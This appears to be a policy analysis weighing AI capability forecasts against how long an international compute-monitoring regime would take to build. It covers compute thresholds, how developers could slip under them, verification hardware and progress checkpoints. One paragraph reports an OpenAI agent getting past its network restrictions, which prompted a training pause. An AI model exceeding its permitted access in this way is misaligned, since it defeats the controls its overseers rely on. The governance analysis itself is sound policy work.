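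The AI Futures Project instead forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median date as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. In August the group reported that its forecast dates had moved slightly earlier.

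The August update includes a simple model of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

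The date depends heavily on the starting value. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 would require almost nine doublings and move the date to spring 2030. Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project finds this encouraging, but the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

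They also compared events with *AI 2027*, their earlier scenario of very rapid progress, and found that progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, estimates a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, so by his estimate there is a 40% chance that a basic inspectorate would have until at least 2030.

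Companies' dates are close to the early end of the range. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An August 2026 Institute for Progress report on automated AI research says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders expect full automation by 2028, and cites a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The report also found conflicting evidence on whether AI is already speeding up progress. Anthropic's benchmarks showed its Mythos models above the previous trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no acceleration as of August.

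The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) far later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 2047.

### Why the dates differ and how the verdict changes

Much of the gap comes from different definitions. The panel was asked about an AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an automated coder could exist for years before that. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows them down. OpenAI's date is a target set by a company with reasons to sound ambitious.

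Some disagreement remains about the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating it. But more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

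| Forecast | Date | Monitoring of AI by then | Nuclear-test network at the same age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, at 75% of the speed in *AI 2027* | mid-2027 | Partial national register at best | No useful data |
| OpenAI's target for an automated researcher | March 2028 | National register and perhaps the first inspection findings | No useful data |
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo's April median | mid-2028 | The same, with inspectors at some of the largest sites | Almost at first useful data |
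| Automated coder, Lifland's April median | mid-2030 | Basic inspections, but probably no reliable checks on computing | Routine service just starting |
| Over 99% of AI research tasks automated, METR's model | 2032 | Perhaps checks on what chips compute | Under 25% certified |
| AGI, the panel's median | 2050 | Everything, if the methods are still current | 89% certified |

The forecasts about AI research are more useful to a monitoring body than the one about AGI. States would want checks in place before companies hand research over to AI systems, because after that progress might speed up and humans would understand less of it. The period to plan for is therefore 2028 to 2032. Planning only for 2028 would be unwise, since three of the six dates in the table fall in 2030 or later.

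On these dates, the national-data schedule is the only one likely to deliver anything before an automated coder arrives in 2028. It would show governments roughly where the compute is. Daley argues that detecting a forbidden training run after developers have finished and copied the model provides information but no warning. A partial register updated quarterly would often have this problem, because a large run can finish within weeks.

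### How a monitoring design goes out of date

An agreement based on compute needs a threshold for the size of training run its rules cover. Ansari points out that the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is fixed, while the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. Other researchers have recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. The EU can update it, but the law has no formula for updating it automatically.

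Raising the threshold to keep up with the largest runs does not account for better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose the January 2027 agreement covers runs above 10^26 FLOP because a model with some dangerous ability needs about that much. Suppose also that the compute needed for that ability falls by two-thirds a year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Date | Compute needed for the same ability | H100 chips needed for a one-month run | Approximate power |
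|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | 38,600 | 39 MW |
| January 2028 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 12,900 | 13 MW |
| January 2029 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4,300 | 4 MW |
| January 2031 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 480 | 0.5 MW |
| January 2033 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 53 | 0.05 MW |

In 2027 the run needs a site that satellites can easily see. By the spring of 2028 it needs less than 10 MW, the level below which satellite images become unreliable for detecting sites. By January 2031, when checks on what chips compute might begin, it needs fewer than 500 chips and uses about one-eightieth of the threshold. Even if the required compute only halved each year, the run would need just 2,400 chips by then.

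If the largest runs kept doubling every six months, they would be 256 times bigger in 2031 than in 2027. The threshold would then cover many ordinary commercial runs and miss the ability it was written to catch.

This objection is weaker for an agreement that aims to monitor only the most capable models, which would still need huge clusters that inspectors could find. But an ability that worried governments in 2027 would remain dangerous in 2031 unless defences had improved, and by then many more developers could afford to build models with it.

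Developers could also avoid the threshold without better algorithms. Ansari describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to train a smaller one that stays under the limit. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without new training by spending more compute on reasoning when it answers a question.

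It may also become harder to see where models are trained. Small companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little network traffic to notice. These models are far smaller than frontier models, but Ansari thinks frontier training could become less visible within a decade if the methods keep scaling.

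Founders can allow for some of this by writing a formula that lowers the threshold each year, or by letting the body change it without a new treaty. A threshold that fell by two-thirds a year would keep pace with the example in the table, but the body would have to monitor many more small sites every year. If the threshold were reviewed only every three years, it could be 27 times too high by the time anyone corrected it. The founders would also need to add tests of what models can do, since compute alone would become a less and less reliable guide to capability.

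### What could change the race

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in 2026 and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent got past its network restrictions. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

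These pauses show that companies will sometimes stop when something goes wrong, but they have little direct effect on a monitoring timeline. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause sets a company back by about an eighth of a doubling, and other companies can keep going.

A deliberate slowdown could matter more. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei called for pacing in September, and Sam Altman agreed.

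If these calls succeeded and delayed every milestone by a year, the automated coder that Kokotajlo forecasts would arrive in mid-2029, just after the slow end of the range for basic inspections. A two-year delay would move it to mid-2030, still before the earliest likely date for checks on what chips compute. Developers would need to delay it by about two and a half to four and a half years to have those checks in place first. A slowdown of a year or two would therefore help the simple parts of a monitoring system much more than the advanced ones.

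The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much longer delay. In its scenario, companies would have created superintelligence in 2030, but an agreement between the United States and China postpones it to 2040. Kokotajlo describes the scenario as a recommendation, and he defended about a decade of slower development in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). According to a summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. That is near the optimistic end of the component estimates and leaves little time to recover from a failed design.

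Rival states need some verification before they trust each other enough to slow down AI development. They could start with limits that simple checks can confirm, such as a cap on the very largest clusters, and tighten them as better verification devices become available. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a staged approach of this kind, along with ways to locate existing chips.

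A serious accident could speed up the signing of an agreement, funding and access to data centres, much as the Gulf War got UN inspectors into Iraq within weeks. Fist agrees with his interviewer that the United States and China began to discuss AI cooperation in 2026 because of Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments.

A crisis would speed up the hardware much less. Fist estimates that engineers must settle a chip design a year before production starts, and that the new chips would need at least another year to make up most of the world's compute. No design is ready, but even if one were ready in January 2027, the chips would not reach that share until January 2029 at the earliest. Published estimates are longer because they include the time to design the chip and allow about four years for it to spread. The Institute for Progress warns that governments under public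 pressure might also choose badly, and cites a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example.

AI could help design the devices and write their software, but this would not shorten the other steps. Suppose it doubled the speed of design and testing. For devices fitted to existing chips, that stage would fall from one to two years to between six months and a year. Manufacture and installation would still take about a year, so the hardware total would fall from two to three years to between one and a half and two. For new chips, the total would fall only from between 5.5 and 8 years to between 4.75 and 6, because most of that time is spent waiting for companies to replace old chips.

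The same AI would also help the companies being monitored, probably sooner, since they have the best models and more engineers. Scher and Thiergart see a different use for AI, as an inspector that both sides trust. It could examine a secret model and report only whether it met the rules. This might reduce the need for people to see company secrets, but the technology does not exist yet, and each side would have to be sure the other had not tampered with the inspector.

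### Signs that an estimate is going wrong

A forecaster can test the component schedule long before its final date. For an agreement signed in January 2027, these are reasonable checkpoints:

| By | What should have happened | What it means if it hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | A secretariat has opened, with money in hand | Most later dates slip by at least the same delay |
| January 2028 | Most of the largest chip owners have declared their chips | The first findings move towards mid-2029 or later |
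| End of 2028 | Engineers have settled a device design that hired attackers could not break | Checks on what chips compute probably slip past 2033 |
| Mid-2029 | Inspectors have visited private data centres in both the United States and China | The obstacle is political, and more money is unlikely to remove it |

If one checkpoint starts late, the forecaster should move the estimate by months. Missing two in a row for the same reason would suggest the whole schedule rests on a wrong assumption, and the forecaster should then re-examine the record of organizations that met similar resistance.

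The AI forecasts also need to be checked against results. Kokotajlo's parameters imply a coding uplift of about 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. If careful measurements still show an uplift near 2 in late 2027, an automated coder in mid-2028 becomes much less likely. OpenAI's target can be checked in March 2028, if someone outside the company judges whether the system does a researcher's work.

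Forecasts have been wrong in both directions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* follows an earlier forecast by the same team, which used data up to April 2026 to predict how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. The median forecast was that this could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The paper roughly estimates that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is already at about 15 to 40 minutes. The model is close to the limit of what the test can measure, so a precise figure isn't possible.

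*AI 2027* erred the other way. Its authors think progress has been slower than they wrote, and that the Chinese government has not yet consolidated the country's AI projects, which the scenario expected in mid-2026. A forecaster who assumed the consolidation would happen might have expected much more urgency in Beijing by now, either to race or to reach an agreement.

### Whether to start now or choose other tools

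The strongest reason to start now is that several of the slow steps have to be done in sequence, so extra money later can't recover the lost time. Scher and Thiergart list the parts that need an early start, including secure processors, data centres that all sides trust, chip tracking and protection against the theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Much of this would be useful for domestic regulation even if states never reached an agreement.

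Experts once argued that seismic instruments could not reliably tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, interviewed with Fist, says this slowed the push for a test ban. Researchers improved the instruments anyway. Waiting for proof that AI monitoring will work could likewise delay the research needed to prove it.

Starting would also be cheap. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, which would help lead a consortium to build and test verification tools. That is about 60% of what the CTBT Commission spends, and it would also pay for the center's other work. Small trials have already begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the hardware company's pilot system for re-running declared work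 on a rack of Nvidia chips, and a test site where the start-up Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack its devices and publish the failures. Fist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could test checks on each other's data centres, which would need no treaty.

Others think the effort belongs elsewhere. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and power shift. He also doubts that states could declare and refit about 99% of the world's AI compute, as the plan requires. Even at 98.5%, the figure in the plan's summary, about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips would remain untracked. A single government holding all of them could perform nearly 8 × 10^26 FLOP in a month.

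Export controls are one alternative. Scher and Thiergart note that if the United States kept its lead through strict chip controls and very strong security, it could govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. This could work faster than an international body because one government can act alone. But it offers China nothing and assumes that the United States would restrain its own companies. Ansari also cites a model in which overly strict controls push a rival to develop its own technology faster, which would shorten the time that chips remain easy to track.

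Governments could also limit chip production. One commenter on *AI 2040*, who had worked on the project, prefers this to suppressing better algorithms and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Inspectors would need to watch only a few factories, which is easier than watching every data centre. But governments would have to give up a great deal of economic growth, and they would still need an agreement with China, which is building its own chip industry.

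These alternatives compete with a monitoring body for political attention more than for money. If an automated researcher arrives in 2028, governments will have to rely mainly on national data, domestic law and the companies, because nothing else will be ready. That is a good reason to put diplomatic effort into those tools first, but a weak one for postponing the research, since states would probably still want stronger checks in 2031, and those would take several years to develop.

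Waiting is risky even if AGI does not arrive until 2050, because governments can impose a common chip design only while a few companies make the chips. Ansari thinks this period may last only about as long as the 5.5 to 8 years needed to develop and spread the new hardware. If so, a delay of even a few years could mean the design is finished too late for governments to require it.
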